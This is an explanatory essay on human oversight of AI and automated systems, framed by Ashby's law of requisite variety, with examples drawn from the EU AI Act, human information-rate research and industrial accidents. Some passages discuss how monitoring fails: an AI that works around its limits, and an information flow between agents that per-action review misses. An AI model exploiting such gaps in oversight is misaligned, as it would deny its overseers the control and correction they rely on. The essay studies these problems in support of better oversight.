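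They say most of the literature treats loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system. They instead ask whether people can still secure what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, and argue that this doesn't always require direct control of the AI. Their main analogy is a delivery company, which controls deliveries without controlling the driving. It sets routes and schedules, offers bonuses for meeting delivery targets, and can send goods another way if bad weather closes a road. A shepherd with a dog can likewise move a flock without directing each sheep.

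Conversely, people can lose control of something they care about without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts, for example, judges might be unable to decide cases reliably even if they could switch off every AI system in the building.

This is a conceptual argument, and its analogies are favourable because drivers generally want their wages and sheep don't look for loopholes. Chin and colleagues require the subordinate's goals to be aligned with those of the person in control wherever the two meet, so their reassuring conclusion wouldn't cover an AI system that worked around its limits. They also recognise that enforcing alignment usually reduces a subordinate's effective variety. The refund software that can't pay more than £50 is safer for the shop, but it can't settle an honest claim for £60.

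The delivery company example shows that people can control a result without controlling each action, but it does not prove that people will keep control of AI.

### Auditing agents that choose their own path

A one-time audit is an extreme case of too little variety in time, like the thermostat that takes one reading a year. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* rejects it as the only oversight for agents that assemble their sequences of actions as they run, because nobody can list all the sequences beforehand.

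The paper correctly calls this an application of Ashby's law, not a proof, since the argument doesn't count the agents' behaviours or address how many of them matter. If an auditor could establish that every path open to an agent had an acceptable result, perhaps because the agent could only read public documents, buffering would absorb the remaining variety and one audit might be enough. The argument is also not an objection to audits that accompany continuous monitoring. An auditor who reviews an agent's limits every year is helping the controller, and the controller can often act slowly without causing problems.

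Continuous monitoring can also fail if it provides the wrong information. In an example from the same paper, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs if information from the documents ends up in a message. A reviewer with unlimited time who approved each action separately could still miss the breach, because the record of each action doesn't show where the message's contents came from.

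Similarly, a log may not show whether a human could have intervened. It may record that an action took place at 10:04, but not who had the authority to stop it or whether they had two minutes or two milliseconds to do so. The paper proposes an experiment in which expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but it reports no results yet.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

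The European Union's AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education and migration. *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In Ashby's terms, the legislator has acted as a controller by naming the essential variables, but has left their exact bounds open.

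The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. They must remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and be able to interpret that output correctly. These abilities concern the information that reaches the overseer, while the remaining two concern the overseer's responses. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

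The stop button is one response that can serve for many disturbances, since the overseer can press it without knowing exactly what has gone wrong. The article requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which matters because stopping works as a general remedy only if its result is acceptable in every row of the outcome table.

The article does not require a person to check every output or to have as much variety as the system. But someone who only set limits and could never intervene in an individual case could not reverse a decision "in any particular situation". The article therefore seems to call for an overseer who can act as a regulator when needed, but does not have to every time. It also allows for tools, because the provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

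The article is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in certain law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Because people must approve each action, the number of people needed grows with the number of identifications. If each check took 30 seconds, two people who both checked every identification could verify 120 an hour, the same number that one person could check alone.

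These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The rules for the Annex III uses were originally due on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, set the later dates. Papers that still give August 2026, including *The CASE Framework*, are out of date on this point.

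The delay leaves two difficulties unresolved. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people, and that many agents may not count as high-risk. The second difficulty is deciding what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. An organisation could give its reviewer a clear display, a manual and a stop button, and still not know how many of the six wrong refunds the reviewer would catch.

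## How much information a person can take in and act on

The number of wrong refunds a reviewer catches depends partly on how fast a person can absorb evidence and respond to it. Like the general in Ashby's exercise, a human regulator needs one link to receive information about the disturbance and another to send out the response, and the link with the lower capacity limits how much the person can regulate.

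The general's signallers can report only about a seventeenth of the variety that the enemy's divisions can produce in a day, and his orders can carry only about a twenty-eighth of it. More signallers would let him receive more information, but the capacity of his orders would still limit how much of the enemy's variety he could counter.

The outgoing link may have to carry changes of target as well as corrections. In another of Ashby's exercises, a controller sends a regulator a changing target at 20 bits a second, while a disturbance produces noise at 5 bits a second. The situation absorbs part of the noise, so only 2 bits a second would reach the outcome if the regulator did nothing. By the law, the regulator needs at least 20 bits a second from the controller and 2 bits a second about the noise. Its output must carry both, a total of 22 bits a second. An overseer who must carry out frequent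 changes of instruction therefore has less capacity left for correcting faults.

### Telling things apart

Soon after Shannon published his theory, psychologists began treating people as communication channels and measuring how much information they could transmit. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which people identify one stimulus at a time with nothing to compare it to. In one, listeners heard tones of different pitch and identified each by its assigned number. They rarely confused the tones in a set of four, but made more mistakes as the set grew. However large the set, their answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits of information per tone, equivalent to identifying about six pitches perfectly. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives about the same average across many such studies.

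This limit applies to each judgement, not to each second, and only to stimuli that differ in one respect. Miller also described listeners who extracted about 7 bits from sounds that varied in six respects at once, enough to sort the sounds into 150 classes. How much a person can take in also depends heavily on the display. An overseer could probably distinguish only six or so levels of risk on a dashboard that used twenty shades of red, but would have no such trouble with a printed number from 1 to 20.

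### Choosing and carrying out a response

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick measured how long people take to choose. His participants watched between two and ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and pressed the key that matched each one. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman then expressed the choices in bits and found a straight line, now called the Hick–Hyman law:

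reaction time = a + bH,

where H is the uncertainty of the choice in bits, and a and b are constants for the person and task. Hyman's participants gained information at about 5 bits a second, so each doubling of the number of equally likely lamps added about a fifth of a second. Hyman also made some lamps light more often than others, and people responded faster to the common ones, which is why the law uses entropy rather than a simple count.

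How much extra choices slow people down depends partly on how naturally the response follows from the signal. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press whichever key vibrated under their finger, and found that adding keys hardly slowed them. People are slower when they have to work out what a signal means. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied both the uncertainty of the stimuli and how long they stayed on the screen. They estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second from how accuracy fell as the information rate rose.

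There is also a limit to how much information people can convey through movement. Paul Fitts had people move their forearms quickly between small targets and recorded at most 10 to 12 bits a second, in bursts of about 20 seconds. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people using a mouse, and less than half a bit a second with the Brainfingers, a device meant to let people point without using their hands.

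### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered measurements from almost a century of such work and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their method is to count the actions that make a difference to a task, allow for how predictable they are, and divide by the time taken. An expert typist makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Some of their other estimates are higher or lower:

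| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Choosing among lamps | about 5 | Hyman's reaction times |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 1 bit per letter |
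| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | About two objects named in half a second |

Their figure of about 7 bits a second for top players of Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks together, seems to be a mistake. A piece with 36 possible placements carries up to 5.2 bits, so three or four pieces a second come to between 16 and 21 bits a second. The correction doesn't affect their main point, which concerns orders of magnitude. They estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

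Because of that gap, measuring only one link can mislead. In another exercise, Ashby asks whether an insect can defend itself against ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that can each carry 20 bits a second. Ashby answers that it can, because the nerve can carry 200 times the required 10 bits a second. A person could not cope with a hundred million such dangers, even though the human eye would pass the same test for that many.

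Ten bits a second is also a rate for experts working at top speed. The New York Times (2024) noted that the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study that the estimate draws on averaged 51 words a minute, not the expert's 120. By Zheng and Meister's arithmetic, that is a little over 4 bits a second.

Most replies to the estimate concern what it leaves out. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. This matters much more for someone who steers a vehicle by hand than for someone who reads an agent's plan and decides whether to approve it. Paradromics, which develops brain–computer interfaces and so has a commercial interest in the question, objects that laboratory tasks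 don't measure most of what people perceive. Someone who sorts pictures into cats and dogs, for example, supplies one bit per picture but sees the whole scene.

The right measure for Ashby's law is the narrow one, which *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes as the uncertainty about the outcome that a person can remove each second. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count because it leaves the text unchanged. Similarly, a detail that an overseer sees but never acts on doesn't help regulate the system. Still, rich perception may explain why people sometimes notice faults that nobody asked them to look for, and a test with two permitted answers cannot measure that ability.

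Human oversight depends on how much a person has to read and work out to arrive at each useful bit, so the gap between 10 bits a second and a computer's enormous internal traffic doesn't show that oversight must fail. At 10 bits a second, a person could in theory transmit 36,000 bits an hour. The refund reviewer, who upholds or reverses 120 decisions an hour, transmits at most 120. The software's errors have an entropy of about 48 bits an hour, which a typist could key in within 5 seconds. The reviewer falls short because finding those 48 bits means reading the claims. At 28 to 45 letters a second, the 30 seconds available for each claim is enough to read roughly 170 to 270 words, with no time left to think about them or look anything up.

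Bits also don't measure importance. Choosing whether to stop a reactor carries at most one bit, and so does choosing between tea and coffee. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that information theory deals with whole sets of messages, while the study of thought usually deals with a particular message.

### How many machines one person can supervise

People do demanding tasks one at a time, which makes it harder to supervise several machines. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which two tasks compete and the second has to wait. They add that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although looking at them all at once would be a great advantage.

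In 2003 the roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of similar robots that one person can run at once. It depends on two times. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator must spend on a robot to get it working acceptably. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the robot then keeps working acceptably with no attention. Each robot takes up the operator for IT out of every IT + NT, so

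fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

In a hypothetical example, a roof-inspection drone needs 20 seconds of instruction and then flies by itself for 100 seconds. The fan-out is 100/20 + 1, so one operator can handle six drones. While one drone flies unattended, the operator has exactly enough time to instruct the other five.

This figure is optimistic. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several uncrewed aircraft, added the time an aircraft spends waiting for attention, including the time the operator needs to work out what is happening to it. If the roof inspector needs 10 seconds for this after each switch, fan-out falls to 100/30 + 1, or about four. The formula also assumes that requests for help arrive one at a time. If a gust hits all six drones at once and each needs help within 30 seconds, the operator can start on the first drone immediately and the second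 after 20 seconds, but reaches the third after 40 seconds, which is too late.

Experiments support the need for slack. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published a study in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which mostly flew themselves. With 16, performance and awareness of the situation were markedly worse. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. In the drone example, four drones would keep the operator busy 67% of the time and six would keep the operator busy all of it.

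These numbers depend partly on how much the machine does itself. Someone who had to steer each missile by hand could hardly have managed two. When neglect time is long, the machine counters most disturbances itself, and the person needs responses only for the rest. If a better drone could fly unattended for 1,000 seconds, fan-out would rise from 6 to 51, provided that each interaction still took 20 seconds. But a drone that solves the easy problems itself will need help mainly with hard ones. If those take 200 seconds each, fan-out falls back to 6. Similarly, an AI agent that works alone for a day may leave its overseer with all of that day's work to understand.

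### Expertise as stored variety

Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of *chunks*, or familiar units, rather than a fixed number of bits. In an experiment he described, people could repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits) after hearing them once, and about five short words from a list of a thousand (about 50 bits). He also concluded that people can remember more by packing more information into each chunk. A person who learns to hear 101 as "five" can remember a much longer string of binary digits than before.

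The extra information comes from what the person already knows. Someone who hears the word "horse" already has its spelling stored, so they need only enough information to pick it out, rather than to specify each of the five letters. A response can work the same way. A pilot who has learned 16 emergency procedures needs 4 bits to choose one, even if each has forty steps that took experts months to devise.

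Under Ashby's law, this pilot still has only 16 responses. Training helps because the 16 procedures fit the emergencies that actually happen, which are a small part of those that conceivably could. Ashby relied on the same kind of regularity in his example of a water bath that is disturbed 400 times in a year by draughts, sunlight and cold objects. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, or 634 bits, but a thermostat with the right response to each of the three disturbances can handle any sequence. It must still detect each disturbance as it comes, which takes up to 1.58 bits, but it never has to work out a new response.

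Experts lose this advantage when the material has no regular pattern. William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could replace about 16 pieces, while a beginner could replace about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Similarly, expert typists slow down sharply on random letters, as Zheng and Meister note. Their knowledge of English no longer helps them. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so at 10 bits a second a typist could manage only about two letters a second instead of ten.

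Experience raises an overseer's capacity only for situations that resemble earlier ones. A reviewer who has read 10,000 refund claims may recognise a common fraud from two details in a few seconds. When the error is of an unfamiliar kind, the reviewer has to read the whole claim and work out what went wrong and what to do about it. An unfamiliar error may also look like a familiar case, leading the reviewer to choose the wrong response quickly and confidently. New software can make errors that no human clerk would make, so years of checking clerks' work may help less than the reviewer expects.

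People can prepare some responses to events they have never experienced. Ashby's example is an observatory director who plans for a supernova, which is unlikely to occur twice in the director's lifetime. The director considers where in the sky it might appear, and whether by day or night, and chooses a photographic plate and filter for each case. When the star explodes, the director needs only a few bits of information to select the right plan, provided that the director considered that case.

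## Whether an overseer must understand the system

The observatory director can choose plates and filters in advance because astronomers know roughly what a supernova will look like. An overseer may likewise need a model of the system as well as a stock of responses. The best-known argument for this is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" in a wide class of cases and concluded that the brain must model its environment, but they proved a much weaker result than the one in the title.

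### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system whose state, S, varies with fixed probabilities. A regulator observes the state and makes a response, R, and a table gives the outcome, E, for each combination of state and response. The regulator may choose its response at random, so its behaviour consists of a probability for each response in each state. It is *optimal* if no other regulator would give the outcomes a lower entropy, H(E). According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, so it always responds to the same state in the same way. "Simplest" means only that it contains no needless randomness.

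Suppose an operator looks after an online shop's payment service, which suffers from three kinds of fault. The frequencies and outcomes are invented:

| Fault | Share of faults | Restart | Roll back the last update | Add servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 1/2 | Working | Slow | Slow |
| Corrupted cache | 1/4 | Working | Working | Slow |
| Bad update | 1/4 | Slow | Working | Slow |

An operator restarts the service for a corrupted cache and rolls back a bad update, but for a memory leak chooses between the two at random with equal probability. The service works after three-quarters of faults and is slow after the rest, so the outcomes have an entropy of 0.81 bits. "Working" is already the more common outcome, so restarting more often after a leak makes the outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. If the operator always restarts after a leak, the entropy is zero. A regulator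 can be improved in this way whenever it lets one state lead to two different outcomes, so under an optimal regulator each state leads to only one outcome.

Restarting and rolling back both fix a corrupted cache, so an operator who chooses between them by coin toss could always pick the same one without changing the outcome. Replacing the coin toss with a fixed choice in every state leaves a mapping from states to actions, which completes the proof.

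### What counts as a model

If the operator settles on restarting for a corrupted cache, the mapping is to restart for a leak or a cache fault and roll back for a bad update. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But a leak and a cache fault lead to the same action, so anyone who watched only the operator's actions couldn't tell them apart. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby describe the regulator as *isomorphic* with the system, meaning that it matches the system state for state, but their proof allows this much cruder correspondence. The whole model would fit on a three-line card, and the operator doesn't have to know what a cache is to use it.

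The "model" may even carry no information. If the operator always adds servers, the service is always slow. The outcomes then have zero entropy, so the operator counts as a good regulator. Harwood (2024) points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that a constant response can satisfy the theorem, and thinks the theorem is more useful when read as a result about random variables and entropy than as one about models.

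A service that is always slow has low entropy, but it is not a success. Conant and Ashby considered other standards, such as whether every outcome falls in an acceptable set. They preferred entropy because it applies even to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. However, minimising entropy can lead to bad choices. Suppose one fault always leaves the service slow, another always leaves it down, and a third lets the operator choose between slow and down. To minimise entropy, the operator should choose whichever is already more common, even if that is down. Most human overseers try to keep outcomes acceptable, and the theorem does not apply to a regulator that is merely good enough.

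### Criticisms and repairs

The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the 1970 paper and complained that it never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion (quoted in a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*). In that article, John Wentworth (2021) objected more specifically that a regulator that simply copied the system's state would count as a model of the system, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly.

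In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives only some evidence, such as an error log, and aims for the best results on average. If two different logs imply the same probabilities for the three faults, the best regulator with no needless variation responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities and then discarded the log. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved a similar result for entropy, which Wentworth had left open. Both results describe the regulator's behaviour and don't show that it calculates any probabilities. A printed table of logarithms, for example, gives correct answers without calculating them.

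Wentworth's main repair does reach inside the regulator. Here the evidence arrives in two instalments, and the regulator has to decide after the first what to remember. The second instalment determines which decision it will face. He showed that the memory must hold the probabilities of the system's states, in some encoding, under four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are the best possible on average.
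- It needs information from the first instalment when it comes to decide.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The possible decisions are so varied that any difference in the probabilities would matter to at least one of them.

An overseer needs a more detailed model of the system as the range of decisions they may face grows. Suppose an operator reads the handover notes at the start of a shift. If the only decision that could arise is whether to roll back the last update, the operator need only remember whether that update is suspect. But if any problem could arise, the operator has to remember how likely each fault is. Someone who has only a stop button can therefore manage with a much cruder model than someone who must repair the system.

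A commenter on Harwood's 2025 post objected that a room thermostat regulates the temperature without modelling anything. The reply was that the theorem is a toy model and probably useless for most practical control. Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under suitable conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a given class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady hum completely, for example, a controller must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle applies only to perfect cancellation, and the controller needs a copy only of whatever generates the hum.

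Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, dropped the assumptions of perfect information and minimum entropy. They called a regulator good if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set forever. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the environment that are compatible with continued success, and treat this list as what the regulator "believes". They proved that such beliefs always change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new readings, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

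The theorem covers far more cases than the original, but only by using a very weak notion of a model. Virgo and colleagues note that it covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one "belief" about the door that never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the regulator and as success. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers must start by building a model.

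### Control without understanding

Even a doorstop can satisfy the 1970 theorem, so the theorem cannot settle how much a human overseer must understand. Ashby had answered that question more directly in his 1958 paper on requisite variety. He argued that if understanding a system means having an isomorphic model of it, an observer cannot understand a system whose variety exceeds the observer's capacity. He added that the system "may nevertheless still be controllable", since the observer may know that certain actions give acceptable results without knowing why. This is compatible with the 1970 theorem, because a list of faults and the actions that cure them is already a mapping from states to responses.

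People who run software often correct faults without understanding them. An operator can roll back a faulty update without knowing which of its 10,000 changed lines is to blame, because the previous version ran acceptably. The operator's confidence comes from how past rollbacks turned out. If all 300 of them worked, the true failure rate is probably no more than about 1%, since an action that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of working 300 times in a row. This reasoning assumes that the rollbacks were independent and that the next case resembles them. Those assumptions come close to holding for a busy service where faults are common, results appear within minutes and the design changes little.

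A fault that happens only once a year would take 300 years to produce a record of 300 cases. An operator can build a record faster by grouping several kinds of fault together, but then needs some reason to think that they will respond in the same way to the same action. Even a partial understanding of the software might supply that reason.

Delayed feedback causes a different problem. Suppose the refund software from the earlier example starts to label honest customers as fraudsters, and the shop finds out only when sales fall six months later. At 600 decisions an hour, day and night, the software will have made about 2.6 million decisions by then. More observation would eventually reveal the harm, but too late to prevent most of it.

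An overseer can avoid some of this delay by acting on advance information, as Ashby's merchants did when they cabled ahead of a ship. But the overseer then has to know which signs precede which harms, and this requires a model of at least part of the system.

An operator's good record can stop predicting future performance as soon as the system is updated. Conant and Ashby noted that their theorem holds only while the probabilities of the system's states are roughly constant. If those probabilities change, the best mapping may change too, and the regulator needs a model that changes with time. Updates can also change the outcome table. Suppose an update converts the payment records to a format that the old version cannot read. Rolling back, which worked 300 times, now stops every payment. Anyone who knew what the update did could have predicted this failure, but nobody could have predicted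 it from the operator's record.

Understanding doesn't guarantee control either. James Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the 1970 paper, connects it with later work on nonlinear dynamics and computation. In his view, a main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction, mechanistic understanding and design are inherently difficult, and he gives chaotic dynamics as an example. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they ruin any long forecast. An overseer could therefore know every rule such a system follows and still be unable to predict what it will do next month.

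### What an explanation has to deliver

An overseer who cannot fully understand a system has to decide which parts of it are worth understanding. An explanation helps with regulation only if it lets the overseer distinguish states that call for different responses. The refund reviewer, for example, has to tell wrong decisions from right ones. If the software writes an equally plausible justification for both, its explanations don't help the reviewer do this, just as the message "I am well" gives no information about the health of a prisoner who is allowed to send nothing else.

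Interpretability tools, which examine an AI model's internal workings, have to meet the same standard. A display of a million internal features would be useless to the reviewer if nothing in it ever changed a decision. A single warning light that reliably came on when the software had ignored a customer's receipt would be valuable, provided it came on before the decision took effect and still worked after the next update.

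*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to stop people from accepting wrong AI answers into two main kinds. Some encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves, which gives them a better model of the case. Others offer explanations or confidence scores to give users a better model of the AI system and its reliability.

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), compared such aids in an experiment where people fact-checked claims with help from an AI assistant. The analysis covered the cases in which the assistant was least confident. Showing people the assistant's explanation, confidence or verdict led them to rely on it too much. These aids raised accuracy when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Showing only the search results and the evidence the assistant had found worked better. People's accuracy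 rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's judgement was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the aid and 61.5% without it, a difference too small to count as an effect.

The evidence therefore didn't do the harm that the other aids did, but it also didn't noticeably help people when the assistant was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most. People still got more than a third of those cases wrong. The analysis also left out the assistant's confident mistakes, which may be harder to catch.

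*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy where the model was right but didn't meaningfully raise it where the model was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The pattern didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

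These results fit older ones. In studies of tasks that people and AI do about equally well, explanations seemed to make people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). When the AI was wrong, they did worse than they would have alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that people also lose accuracy when they ignore correct advice. It treats getting better reasoning from human raters as a problem of interaction design.

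Part of that problem is that people may not read what they receive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to what was initially assumed. At the speeds given earlier, reading a 100-word explanation would also take 11 to 18 of the refund reviewer's 30 seconds. Unless the explanation shows the reviewer where in the claim to look, that time would be better spent on the claim itself.

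## What happens when overseers fall short

A human regulator needs to know what has gone wrong, and needs time to act and an action that works. Accident investigators have described cases in which each of these was missing. Limited human capacity seldom explains such failures by itself, because decisions about displays, procedures and training also affect what overseers can do.

### Too many alarms

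At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the panel went out, which showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They also inferred from a gauge that the cooling system was too full, and cut back the emergency water supply. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and part of the core melted.

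More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. If 100 alarms went on and off independently, they would carry up to 100 bits, but many of these alarms had the same few causes, so their real variety was much lower. Closing one valve would have stopped the leak, and the operators could have closed it from the beginning, but they didn't know they needed to.

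Ashby's law helps to explain why nobody could respond to each alarm separately. The operators had to pick out the important ones, and the control room was not designed to help them do so. The President's Commission found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. Daily practice made the alarms even less useful. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, and an alarm that is always lit carries no information. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered an indicator light for one of the emergency water valves.

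An oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a similar flood of alarms on 24 July 1994. After an electrical storm disturbed the plant, a control valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the storm, an explosion injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds.

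Nobody could read an alarm, trace its cause and respond in that time. The excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. But the regulator also listed poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Staff had also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A shutdown would have been a single response to many different faults, and they had hours to order it.

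### Too little time

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its software sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that told this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once activated the old function.

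When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 a second, which was too fast for a human reviewer to approve them one at a time.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits that applied and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. While the router was still trading, engineers tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

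The trading was so fast that the delay cost about $10 million a minute, but its speed doesn't explain the delay. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, and deciding whether to disconnect it takes one bit of information. Knight, however, gave its engineers no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight also had an earlier chance to act. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the disused function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event. Ashby's law requires someone or something to respond fast enough, so it applies to the automatic limit that Knight lacked as much as to the staff. It doesn't show that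 the staff were bound to fail, since Knight had barely prepared them for the task.

### Too few usable responses

An overseer can also see a fault but have no way to correct it. *There is no escape from Ashby's Law*, a blog post about software failures, gives the example of balancing a broomstick on one hand. If the hand can move only forwards and backwards, the broomstick will fall to the side, however closely the person watches it. In Ashby's terms, ten distinguishable tilts forwards and backwards combined with ten from side to side make 100 disturbances, and a hand with only ten positions leaves at least ten different outcomes.

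The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced something close to this on 10 March 2019, according to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. Their Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The sensor failed just after take-off, and the software acted on the false reading. Within about a minute of the software's first intervention, the pilots switched off the electric motor it worked through, as Boeing's procedure required.

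With the motor off, the pilots had to adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried it and said it wasn't working, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail. The data suggest that the pilots then turned the motor back on. The software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

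The pilots had noticed the fault and knew the prescribed response, but by the time they tried the wheel, it no longer had the effect they needed. A count of their available responses would not have shown this. Investigators disagreed about how far the crew's own actions had narrowed their options. Ethiopia's bureau blamed the design, which relied on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had managed the aircraft's speed and followed the procedures. On that view, the crew had a usable response earlier in the flight, and training might have preserved it.

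### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such emergencies are so hard for people to handle. She noted that designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people whatever tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. People are also supposed to take over when the automation fails, but they lose the skill to do so because the automation normally does the work.

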